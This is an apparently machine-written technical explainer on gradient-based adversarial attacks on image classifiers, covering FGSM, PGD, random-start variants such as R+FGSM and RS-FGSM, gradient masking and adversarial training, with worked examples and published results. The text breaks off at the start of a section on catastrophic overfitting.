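# Random starts, added noise and combined losses in gradient-based adversarial attacks

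## How gradient-based attacks work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. Most research concerns image classifiers, where the change can be too faint for a person to notice. In the best-known case, described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, and the network GoogLeNet classified the result as a gibbon.

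A gradient-based attack finds changes to an image that fool a classifier, using the classifier's own gradients, which measure how fast the output responds to each pixel. Researchers use these attacks mostly to measure robustness. If an attack fails, the classifier may be robust, or the attack may have gone in a bad direction or stopped too early, and it is hard to tell which from the outside. Several simple techniques make a failed search less likely. The attack can first move to a random point, run again from other starting points, average its gradients over noise, or use more than one loss function.

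### The problem an attack solves

An attack starts with an image x whose d pixel values lie between 0 and 1, its correct label y, and a classifier f. The attacker adds a perturbation δ that changes no pixel value by more than a budget ε. This constraint is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry of δ. The allowed images fill a box around x with sides of length 2ε, called the ℓ∞ ball. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common budget is 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255.

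The attacker wants a point in that box where the classifier errs. The most direct measure of this is the 0–1 loss, which equals 1 when the predicted label is wrong and 0 when it is right. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) points out that this loss is discontinuous, which makes it useless for a gradient method. Along a path from x towards the edge of the box, the loss stays at 0 until the decision boundary, where it jumps to 1. Before the boundary the gradient is zero, so it doesn't show where the boundary lies, and at the jump the gradient doesn't exist.

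Attacks therefore maximise a surrogate loss L, a differentiable function that generally grows as the model's support for the right label weakens. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. The attack becomes a constrained maximisation:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1 in every pixel.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) argues that an attack can maximize the surrogate loss perfectly and still fail to find a misclassification. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a ten-class model gives the right class a probability of 0.11 at one allowed point and each of the other nine about 0.099. The model classifies this point correctly, and the cross-entropy is 2.2. At another allowed point, the right class gets 0.49 and one other class gets 0.51. The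 model misclassifies this point, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attack that returned the point with the highest cross-entropy would therefore return the correctly classified one.

### One step: FGSM

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the cheapest way to attack the maximisation. Close to x, they replaced the loss with its linear approximation, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Each pixel now contributes its own separate term, so the best allowed choice is to move every pixel by the full ε, upwards where its gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. This is the Fast Gradient Sign Method, or FGSM:

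x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

For a two-pixel image, let x = (0.50, 0.40), ε = 0.10 and the gradient be (2.0, −0.5). The signs are +1 and −1, so x′ = (0.60, 0.30), and the linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.10 × (2.0 + 0.5) = 0.25. The sizes of the gradient's entries affect this prediction but not the step, so both pixels move by 0.10 even though the loss is four times as sensitive to the first.

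Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that in a linear model with n weights of average size m, changing each pixel by at most ε can shift the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even if ε is fixed. For linear models, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within this limit. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of their logistic regression model, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset, from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network trained to recognise all ten digits had an error rate of 89.4% at the same ε.

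In a deep network, the linear approximation holds only near x, but FGSM relies on it to spend the whole perturbation budget in a single step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed to be fast rather than to find the best perturbation.

### Many steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. The update is

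xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))],

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any point outside the box to the nearest point inside it. (The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because one can equally regard the method as descent on the negative loss.) For the ℓ∞ ball, projection is nothing more than clipping each pixel separately; Kim (2020), in *Torchattacks*, a description of a software library of attacks, writes it as min(max(x′, x − ε), x + ε). A further clip keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

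In the same two-pixel image, x = (0.50, 0.40) and ε = 0.10, so the first pixel must stay between 0.40 and 0.60 and the second between 0.30 and 0.50. Suppose that PGD, with α = 0.04, has reached (0.57, 0.42), where the gradient is (1.2, −0.7). The next step leads to (0.61, 0.38). The first pixel is 0.01 too high, so the projection moves the point to (0.60, 0.38). Suppose the gradient there is (−0.3, −0.9). Its first component has changed sign, so the next step lowers the first pixel and leads to (0.56, 0.34), which needs no projection. FGSM computes only one gradient, so it could not have adjusted to this change.

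Durgule (2026) used typical settings in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, running PGD for 20 steps of size 0.25ε on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Together, the steps cover 5ε per pixel, or 2.5 times the width of the box, and the loss levelled off before the last step. Each run began at a random point in the box. To measure robustness, Durgule ran the attack three times per image and kept the worst result for the model.

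The box must stay centred on the original image throughout the attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) corrects an earlier version of the report that got this wrong. The attack in that version ran in stages, and the code measured the limit at each stage from the output of the previous one. After k stages a pixel could have moved by up to k · 8/255, and the perturbations were ten times larger than the defence allowed.

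### What the attacker knows and wants

FGSM and PGD need white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Real attackers more often have only black-box access, but Antoniou and colleagues note that researchers usually test defences with white-box attacks because these are much stronger. A black-box attacker can also rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made using one model to fool another.

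The formulas above describe untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label t, so the attacker computes the loss for t instead of y and changes the input to reduce it. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the targeted version of FGSM as x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), t)). Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. FGSM and PGD don't minimize the perturbation and typically end at the edge of the budget.

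### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. The attack success rate is the share that the attack breaks, but papers differ on whether they count all test inputs or only those the model classified correctly before the attack. Zhang and colleagues report a 52% success rate for AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, against a model for CIFAR-100, the hundred-class companion of CIFAR-10. The model's robust accuracy was 47.9%, so they evidently counted all test images, including the 35.9% that the model misclassified before any attack. Among the 64.1% that it originally classified correctly, the success rate would be about 25%.

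Suppose an attack breaks 40 of 100 test images. Anyone can confirm those 40 failures by running the model on the perturbed images. For the other 60, we know only that this attack found no adversarial example, and any of them may still have one within the allowed perturbations. True robust accuracy on the 100 images is therefore at most 60% and could be zero. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define adversarial risk as the average loss when every input receives its worst allowed perturbation. They define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the true adversarial risk minus the risk measured with that attack.

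A defence's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10, from 75% to below 10% with an attack that estimates slopes from pairs of nearby outputs instead of using the model's gradients. A denoising defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 75% to 0%. Zhang and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a more recent CIFAR-10 defence from about 62% under AutoAttack to 11% with an attack tailored to how the defence works.

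Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs, has held up far better. Mądry and colleagues express it as a two-layer problem of finding the model parameters θ that minimise the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), where the inner maximum is the attack problem. In practice, PGD approximates this maximum at each training step. When Uesato and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained model, the accuracy listed in their summary fell only from 47% to "<47%". That figure is still an upper bound, and a lower bound requires a mathematical certificate, a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the label.

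The upper bound is valid only if the attack stays within the perturbation budget ε. The first version of the attack by Zhang and colleagues exceeded its budget, and "adversarial examples" found that way are not evidence about robustness at the stated ε.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead attacks even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Such a model can score well under attack without being robust.

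A one-pixel example shows why the starting point matters. The pixel's value is 0.50, the attack can change it by at most 0.10, and the loss at 0.50 is 0.30. As the pixel value increases, the loss first dips to 0.25 at 0.52, then climbs steeply to 2.0 at 0.60, where the classifier makes an error. As the pixel value decreases, the loss rises slowly, reaching 0.40 at the edge of the allowed range, and the classifier stays correct throughout. The slope at the original value is negative, so FGSM lowers the pixel value to 0.40 and fails. PGD from the same start also moves in that direction, in smaller steps, and stays there. An attack that started at 0.53 would have a positive slope and would reach the adversarial example by following it. R+FGSM applies this idea by taking a small random step before the FGSM step.

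Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found this shape in an Inception v3 image classifier that had been adversarially trained with a single-step attack. The loss curved sharply very close to the data point, and the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss further away. The gradient's average norm was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for an ordinarily trained Inception v3, so a check for vanishing gradients would not have detected the problem.

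In other models the gradient does vanish. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that some ballot-reading networks often gave one class a confidence of exactly 1, and the limits of floating-point arithmetic then left the attack with gradients of zero. With randomised defences, the problem is that the gradient changes each time the attack computes it. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues define gradient masking as a defence mechanism, which suggests intent, but the ballot networks had no such mechanism and the Inception network acquired its masking in training. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) introduced a separate term, "obfuscated gradients", for masking that necessarily results from a defence's design.

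### Four meanings of "ensemble"

The word "ensemble" has several different meanings in the literature. It can mean using several surrogate losses within a single attack run, which is more clearly called "loss combination". For instance, Antoniou and colleagues switch from one loss to another partway through PGD. It can also mean an attack ensemble, which runs several complete attacks on each input and keeps the worst result for the model. AutoAttack is an attack ensemble, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool of RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models.

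An ensemble can also consist of models. *MUTEN* (2021) presents a method that derives an ensemble of altered models from the target, without extra training, and attacks them to get past the target's gradient masking. Ensemble adversarial training, described by Tramèr and colleagues, is a defence that adds adversarial examples made on other, fixed models to the training data. Because those models are fixed, the model being trained cannot weaken the attack by distorting its own gradients.

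Loss combinations and attack ensembles both try to search the box of allowed perturbations more thoroughly without changing the target model. A loss combination can divide the steps of one run among its losses. An attack ensemble runs every attack in full, but on a model without randomness, adding an attack can only lower the measured robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. Adding a loss to a run may raise the measured robust accuracy, because it changes the path of the search and may lead away from an adversarial example that the original loss would have found.

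## A random step before a single gradient step

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues proposed R+FGSM as a way to get a single-step attack past gradient masking with little computation. The attack takes a small random step before the gradient step. They called it RAND+FGSM in the first version of their paper.

The attack has one extra parameter, the size α of the random step, which must be smaller than ε. Its two moves are

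x′ = x + α · sign(z), where every entry of z is a separate draw from a normal distribution centred on 0,

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(f(x′), y)), with the gradient taken at x′.

The attack uses only the sign of the Gaussian noise, so the random step moves each pixel up or down by α, independently and with equal probability. The random and gradient steps together can't shift a pixel by more than α + (ε − α) = ε, so the attack stays within the budget without projection. It still computes only one gradient, as FGSM does.

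The two-pixel image is again (0.50, 0.40), with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.05. If the coin tosses move the first pixel up and the second down, x′ = (0.55, 0.35). If the gradient at that point is (1.4, 0.6), both signs are positive, so both pixels rise by the remaining 0.05 and the attack ends at (0.60, 0.40). The first pixel has moved by the full budget, but the second is back where it began because the gradient step undid the random one.

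For ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues used a targeted version called R+Step-LL, which takes a random step before Step-LL ("least likely"). Step-LL is FGSM aimed at the class to which the model gives the lowest probability. The researchers avoided using the correct label in the attack because of label leaking, in which a model trained on such attacks can learn to recognise the perturbation that goes with each label and infer the label from it.

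### The degenerate minimum

The attack was a response to a flaw in an early form of adversarial training. Searching for the highest loss in the box takes many gradient computations per image, so early work on ImageNet used the loss at the one point that a single-step attack returns. With FGSM as the attack, training then looks for parameters θ that

minimise the average of L(f(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))), y).

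The parameters determine both the loss at the attacked point and, through the gradient, which point is attacked. The average can therefore become small because the loss is low throughout the box, which is what the developers want, or because the gradient at x points towards a corner with low loss even though the loss stays high in much of the box. The training objective doesn't distinguish between these cases. Tramèr and colleagues called the second one a degenerate minimum.

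To find out whether training had ended up there, they compared an ordinary Inception v3 with one adversarially trained on Step-LL. For each network, they divided the loss the single-step attack reached by the best loss stronger attacks found. The ratio was 19% for the ordinary network and 7% for the adversarially trained one.

Cross-entropy keeps growing long after the predicted label has changed, so an attack can reach a small share of the possible loss and still cause errors on most images, as Step-LL did on the ordinary network. The fall from 19% to 7% is more informative than either level. The stronger attacks may also have missed the true maximum, in which case both ratios are too high.

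A second measurement was the cosine similarity between the single-step perturbation and the one from a multi-step attack, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It averaged 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. If both perturbations moved every pixel by the full ε, their signs would agree on 56.5% of the pixels at a similarity of 0.13 and on 51% at 0.02. The gradient at the image therefore gave hardly any information about where a longer search would end up in the adversarially trained network.

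Tramèr and colleagues concluded that single-step attacks on the adversarially trained network were weak because training had damaged the linear approximation itself. If the network had only become robust to the kind of perturbation used in training, its gradients should still yield perturbations that harm other networks, but they did so less than usual. The ordinary Inception v3 had an error rate of 22.0% without any attack, 43.8% on single-step perturbations made on Inception v4, and 36.4% on those made on the adversarially trained v3.

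The effect is easier to picture on MNIST, where the first version of the paper found that perturbations from an adversarially trained classifier often traced the digit's outline and did little more than fade it. When Tramèr and colleagues raised ε to 1, so that the signed gradient replaced the image, the model still classified 43% of the digits correctly.

They also counted, for 500 correctly classified ImageNet images, how many mutually perpendicular directions close to the gradient led to an error. At budgets of 10/256 and above, the adversarially trained Inception v3 had no such directions for about 80% of the images. For most of the others it had at least 90, and the search allowed at most 100. Masking on most images but not on others would produce this split, which would be unlikely if the network had become evenly more robust.

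The same thing happens on CIFAR-10. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) followed a large network, WideResNet-28-10, through training on FGSM. Early in training, FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts. By the end, the gap between them was large at ε = 8/255, and the loss surface had become sharply curved near the images. A network trained on PGD showed only a small gap at both stages. So the masking developed while the network was learning to withstand FGSM.

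If the problem arises because θ controls the attack, it should shrink when other models supply some of the perturbations. Ensemble adversarial training does this. It raised the ratio from 7% to 13% or 18% for Inception v3, depending on the set of helper models, and from 8% to 14% for Inception-ResNet v2. These figures are all below the 19% of the ordinary Inception v3, so the linear approximation regained much of its lost quality but did not become especially good.

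### What the noise costs

The random step uses part of the budget, and on many pixels the gradient step then moves in the opposite direction. With α = ε/2, which Tramèr and colleagues used on ImageNet, both steps have the same size, so a pixel moves by ε if their signs agree and by 0 if they differ. The random signs are independent of the image, so if the gradient's signs don't depend on the noise, about half of the pixels end up unchanged.

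This reduces the perturbation's Euclidean (ℓ2) length. For an image with d pixel values, FGSM's perturbation has length ε√d. If only half of those values change, the length is ε√(d/2), about 0.71 times FGSM's. The ℓ∞ norm is still ε, so comparing the attacks at the same ε doesn't account for this difference.

If the loss is exactly linear, with gradient g, FGSM raises it by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|). R+FGSM gains the full ε|gᵢ| from each pixel value where the random step and the gradient have the same sign, and nothing where their signs differ, so its expected gain is half of FGSM's. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the gain typically varies by only about 2% of its average from one draw of the noise to the next if all the gradient's entries are equally large.

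For other values of α, a pixel with disagreeing signs moves by ε − 2α along the gradient's sign, and the average over both cases is

½ · ε + ½ · (ε − 2α) = ε − α.

On a linear loss, the noise adds nothing on average, so R+FGSM produces the same expected increase in loss as FGSM with the smaller budget ε − α. With the MNIST values in the first version of the paper, ε = 0.3 and α = 0.05, R+FGSM achieves 83% of FGSM's expected increase, and its perturbation has 85% of the ℓ2 length.

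Clipping changes this calculation slightly. Over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly black or white, and the code that Tramèr and colleagues published clips the image to valid values after the random step as well as at the end. When the gradient at a black pixel (value 0) is positive, an upward random step takes the pixel to 0.05, and the gradient step then takes it to 0.30. If the random step is downward, clipping keeps the pixel at 0, and the gradient step takes it to 0.25. The two directions are equally likely, so the average is 0.275, compared with 0.30 for FGSM. The noise therefore reduces the average change to such a pixel by about 8%, instead of 17% without clipping.

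R+FGSM cannot do better than FGSM on a linear loss, because FGSM's step already maximizes the loss within the box. If R+FGSM reaches a higher loss than FGSM, the loss must be curved.

### How curvature can repay the cost

A single pixel is enough to show the effect. Let δ be its change, with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.05, and let the loss be

L(δ) = L₀ − 2δ + 400δ³.

The slope is −2 + 1200δ². At the original value, δ = 0, it is −2, so FGSM lowers the pixel by the full 0.10. The loss there is L₀ + 0.2 − 0.4 = L₀ − 0.2, so the attack has lowered the loss and made the classifier's answer safer.

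The slope is −2 + 3 = +1 at both −0.05 and +0.05, so R+FGSM always takes its gradient step upwards. If the coin toss also went up, the pixel ends at +0.10, where the loss is L₀ − 0.2 + 0.4 = L₀ + 0.2. If the toss went down, the pixel returns to 0 and the loss is still L₀. On average, the loss rises by 0.1.

On a straight line of slope 2, where L(δ) = L₀ + 2δ, FGSM gains 0.2. R+FGSM again ends at +0.10 half the time and at 0 half the time, so its average gain is 0.1, as before. In this example, the curvature doesn't change R+FGSM's average gain, and all of the difference comes from how badly FGSM does on the curve.

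Two gradient steps of 0.05 on the curved loss gain nothing. The first follows the slope at the original value down to −0.05. The slope there is positive, so the second step returns to 0. A random first step does better because it goes the right way half the time, while the first gradient step always goes the wrong way.

Taking many tiny steps doesn't solve the problem either. As δ goes below zero, the loss first rises to a small peak of about L₀ + 0.05 at δ = −0.04, and an attack using very short gradient steps would get stuck there. The gradient at the original image gives the right direction only for perturbations this small.

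In the first version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues plotted a surface much like this for an adversarially trained MNIST model. They moved one image along the model's own signed gradient and along that of a different model. In the direction of the model's own gradient, the loss rose sharply very close to the image but barely changed over longer distances. Over those longer distances, following the other model's gradient led to an adversarial example.

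### The ImageNet test

Tramèr and colleagues tested three attacks, each on 10,000 random ImageNet images with ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2. The attacks were Step-LL, R+Step-LL, and two gradient steps towards the least likely class. The table gives top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's top prediction is wrong. The error rates without an attack come from the full test set.

| Network | No attack | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two gradient steps |
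|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarial training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary training | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarial training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 looks almost immune to Step-LL, which adds less than five percentage points to the network's error rate on clean images. With a random step first, the attack adds about 43 points and uses the same number of gradient computations. The network was the same in both measurements, so most of its apparent robustness came from where the attack computed the gradient.

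The networks with ordinary training also did worse against R+Step-LL, by 10.4 points for Inception v3 and 5.6 for Inception-ResNet v2, while Inception v4 went from 60.2% to 70.5%. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that loss functions are generally less smooth close to the data. R+Step-LL's shorter gradient step can't explain its success by avoiding an overshoot at 16/256, although Kurakin and co-workers had found earlier that FGSM sometimes does better with a smaller ε. In the first version of the paper, plain FGSM with budget ε − α was weaker than FGSM with the full ε on every model. On a linear loss, R+FGSM would be only about as good as that shortened FGSM, but it was better than the full-length one.

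The comparison with two gradient steps is the most informative because the attacks are so similar. The paper's iterative attack divides the budget equally among its steps, so with two steps, it and the random-start attack both move every pixel by ε/2, compute a gradient at the new point, and move every pixel by another ε/2. They differ only in the first move, where the iterative attack uses the signs of the gradient at the original image and the random-start attack uses random signs. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the random signs gave an error rate 6.5 points higher. With 10,000 images, chance in the choice of images accounts for about half a point in each error rate, which is too little to explain the difference.

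Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this network's local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. This claim is about a first step of ε/2, or eight brightness levels. The gradient can still be correct at the point where the attack computes it, as the sharp rise in loss very near the image suggests. In a space with so many pixels, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so on average it neither helps nor harms to first order. A gradient step can do worse than a random one only if it leads to a point where the next gradient is less useful, as in the one-pixel example.

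In the other networks, the first gradient step beat the random step, by 6.3 points on the ordinary Inception v3, 13.6 on the ordinary Inception-ResNet v2 and 4.1 on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. The last of these had severe masking, with a single-step ratio of only 8%, and Step-LL had little effect on it. A gradient step can therefore beat a random one even when masking is severe, so this result doesn't prove that the gradient is sound. After ensemble adversarial training, two gradient steps again beat R+Step-LL on Inception v3, which suggests that its gradients had become more informative. But the network was still about as vulnerable to R+Step-LL as before, so it had not become robust to an attacker who could use those gradients.

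### Where the random step did not help

On MNIST, the results were less uniform. Tramèr and colleagues tested five architectures, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training on FGSM. Model B uses input dropout, which randomly drops a fifth of the input pixels during training, and B* is the same network without it.

| Architecture | Ordinary: FGSM | Ordinary: R+FGSM | Adversarial: FGSM | Adversarial: R+FGSM |
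|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64.7% | 69.7% | 2.2% | 14.8% |
| B | 85.0% | 86.0% | 11.6% | 11.1% |
| B* | 75.7% | 74.1% | 4.3% | 40.6% |
| C | 81.8% | 81.8% | 3.7% | 17.1% |
| D | 92.4% | 95.4% | 25.5% | 47.5% |

The random step lowered the error rate for adversarially trained B and ordinary B*, and left it unchanged for ordinary C. In the notes released with their code, Tramèr and colleagues say that R+FGSM beats FGSM on any model, which was true of the first version's results but not of these. They also warn that results can vary by a few percent between runs because of the graphics hardware. The two decreases, of 0.5 and 1.6 points, are within that range, which suggests that the random step made no clear difference to these models.

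Input dropout is a good explanation for the result on adversarially trained B. It shows the model randomly altered images during training, so a gradient that is misleading at one exact point does less to lower the training loss. Tramèr and colleagues compared dropout to training on a randomised single-step attack. The ratio of FGSM's loss to the best loss found supports them. Adversarial training lowered it from 25% to 8% for B, but from 23% to 1% for B*, which has no input dropout. The random step also raised the error rate of adversarially trained B* from 4.3% to 40.6%, the largest jump in the table. Dropout slowed training considerably, however, and brought only marginal benefit to the other architectures.

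The ratio is a poor guide to how much the random step will help. For the adversarially trained models A and C, the ratio was 0% and the gains were 12.6 and 13.4 points. For D, a fully connected network that stayed close to linear, the ratio was higher, at 16%, yet the gain was 22 points. One reason may be that the ratio measures loss while the table reports errors, and a small rise in loss can change many predicted labels if the images are already near the decision boundary.

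R+FGSM also doesn't find everything that FGSM misses. Tramèr and colleagues used plain FGSM to make perturbations on an ordinary model, B, and then tested them on an adversarially trained model, C. These perturbations caused 29.3% errors, while R+FGSM, with full access to C, caused 17.1%. Reporting robustness from R+FGSM alone would therefore still have overstated it.

The size of the effect is also unstable. In the first version of the paper, the random step raised the figure for adversarially trained A from 3.6% to 34.1%, a gain of 30.5 points, compared with 12.6 in the later version. The first model had six epochs of adversarial training (passes through the training data) and the later one had twelve. This difference in training may explain the gap, but two models are too few to tell. The random step helps against A in both versions, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how much.

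### Weaker transfer

The gains described so far are for white-box attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues made perturbations on one network and tested them on another, the random step weakened the attack. Step-LL examples made on Inception v4 gave the adversarially trained Inception v3 an error rate of 36.3%, compared with 31.4% for R+Step-LL examples. The error rate without an attack was 22.0%, so the random step removed about a third of the increase caused by Step-LL.

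The cancellation of pixels plausibly explains this. The random signs are only noise to the second network, and about half the pixels have not moved. If that network's loss is roughly linear along the perturbation, the expected increase in loss is half of what the same gradient signs would have produced at full length. In a white-box attack, the better gradient at x′ can make up for the smaller increase. But the random step helps there by escaping sharp curvature in the first network's loss, which brings no particular advantage on the second.

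The random step weakened transfer more for some pairs of networks than for others. When adversarial examples made on Inception v4 were tested on the ordinary Inception v3, the error rate was 42.6% with R+Step-LL and 43.8% with Step-LL. When the examples were made on the adversarially trained v3 instead, the rate was 26.7% with R+Step-LL, not far above the rate without any attack, and 36.4% with Step-LL. In earlier experiments, attacks with many gradient steps were also stronger on the network that supplied the gradients and weaker on others.

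With Step-LL, the adversarially trained Inception v3 was more vulnerable to examples transferred from Inception v4 (36.3%) than to an attack on its own gradients (26.6%), although full access to a model should make an attacker stronger. This reversal is now a familiar warning sign of gradient masking. The random step also removed the reversal. With R+Step-LL, the direct attack reached 64.8%, far above every transferred attack.

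### Later versions and present use

The name R+FGSM now covers more than one attack. Kim's version for the Torchattacks library takes one random step of size α, then any number of gradient steps of size ε − α, clipping to the box after each. Kim's example uses two steps. The library's current documentation lists a default of ten steps for its RFGSM function, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. If the function follows Kim's formula, those ten steps are 6/255 each and could cover 60/255 in total, in a box only 16/255 wide. That would be much closer to PGD with a small random start and large steps than to the 2017 attack.

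Other software follows the original single-step attack. Villalba's (2020) *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.rand_fgsm_attack*, part of a Johns Hopkins University library, takes ε and α, stops with an error unless α is smaller than ε, and has no setting for the number of steps. Two researchers using different software could therefore both report results for "R+FGSM" after running attacks of very different strength.

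*RDI* (2025), which proposes a new measure of robustness, cites the 2017 attack but runs it for 40 iterations on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the step size is 0.0025 and the budget is 0.1. If the step size has its usual meaning, ten gradient steps move a pixel by at most 0.025, a quarter of the budget. If it is α in Kim's formula, each gradient step is 0.0975, almost the whole budget. The paper's description fits both readings, so a reader would need the code to know which attack produced the results.

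R+FGSM is now mainly of historical interest as a way of measuring robustness. Wiyatno and colleagues gave it its own entry among 29 attacks in their 2019 review, but two evaluations from 2026 leave it out. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* uses FGSM, PGD with a random start, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for small perturbations in the ℓ2 norm. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* lists six widely used attacks, including FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack but not R+FGSM. Two papers are a small sample, but evaluators would have good reason to skip R+FGSM. Tramèr and colleagues themselves described it as a single-step variant of PGD. PGD with a random start also begins away from the original image, and it then uses many more gradients, which can correct a bad first move.

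The single noisy step stayed in use longer in adversarial training, where the attack runs on every batch of images and each extra gradient adds a lot of computation. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) describes R+FGSM as a partial solution to the masking problem. Later methods improved on it by drawing the starting point from the full budget instead of a small part of it.

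## Training on noisy single-step attacks

R+FGSM exposes the masking that FGSM training produces, so Tramèr and colleagues tried training on R+FGSM examples instead. On MNIST, this made their network robust to R+FGSM but to little else. It classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of the examples from a 20-step PGD attack.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained ten MNIST networks this way from different random seeds. Robust accuracy averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36.06 points, so some networks must have been fairly robust and others hardly robust at all. The 18.0% may therefore be partly due to luck. When Wong and colleagues changed both the noise and the step size, the average rose to 86.21% and the standard deviation fell to 0.75 points.

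### RS-FGSM

Their attack is now usually called RS-FGSM, for "random start". For each training image it computes

δ₀ = a separate uniform draw from [−ε, ε] for every pixel,

δ = clip(δ₀ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ₀), y)), −ε, ε),

and the model then updates its parameters on x + δ. R+FGSM splits the budget between its two moves, whereas RS-FGSM lets them overshoot and clips the sum. Wong and colleagues recommend α = 1.25ε, which is 10/255 at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

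If a pixel has a positive gradient and the noise lowers it by 5 brightness levels, the step of 10 brings the total change to +5. If the noise raises it by 3, the total is +13, which clipping reduces to +8. The lowest possible noise, −8, gives a total of +2. Every pixel therefore ends 2 to 8 levels from its original value, in the direction of its gradient's sign, and about five in eight end at the full 8.

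The idea came from "free" adversarial training, an earlier method that uses each gradient to update both the attack and the model's parameters. That method starts each attack from the perturbation left over from the previous one, and Wong and colleagues suspected that the benefit came simply from starting away from zero. They tested this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, measuring robust accuracy with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts.

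| Training attack starts from | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Uniform noise | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Uniform noise | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Uniform noise | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Starting from the previous batch's perturbation worked nearly as well as starting from fresh noise, even though that perturbation was computed for different images. On MNIST, the type of noise mattered more than the step size. Uniform noise with R+FGSM's half-budget step gave 72.92%, while R+FGSM's own noise with a full step gave 26.53%.

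In Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, seven-step PGD training reached 50.69%, 4.6 points more than RS-FGSM, when both used the same techniques for speeding up training. PGD took 69 minutes and RS-FGSM took 12. The paper described RS-FGSM as being as effective as PGD training, but the PGD result it matched, 45.80%, came from an older paper that used a different network and a weaker test attack.

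The robustness from RS-FGSM training was real, at least on MNIST. Wong and colleagues used integer programming to compute the exact robust accuracy of small networks at ε = 0.1, so gradient masking could not inflate the result. The exact accuracy was 96.8% after RS-FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. PGD attacks had given an estimate of 97.53% for the RS-FGSM network, less than one percentage point too high.

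### Catastrophic overfitting

Both zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained on a single-step attack gains robustness for a while, then suddenly loses all of it.

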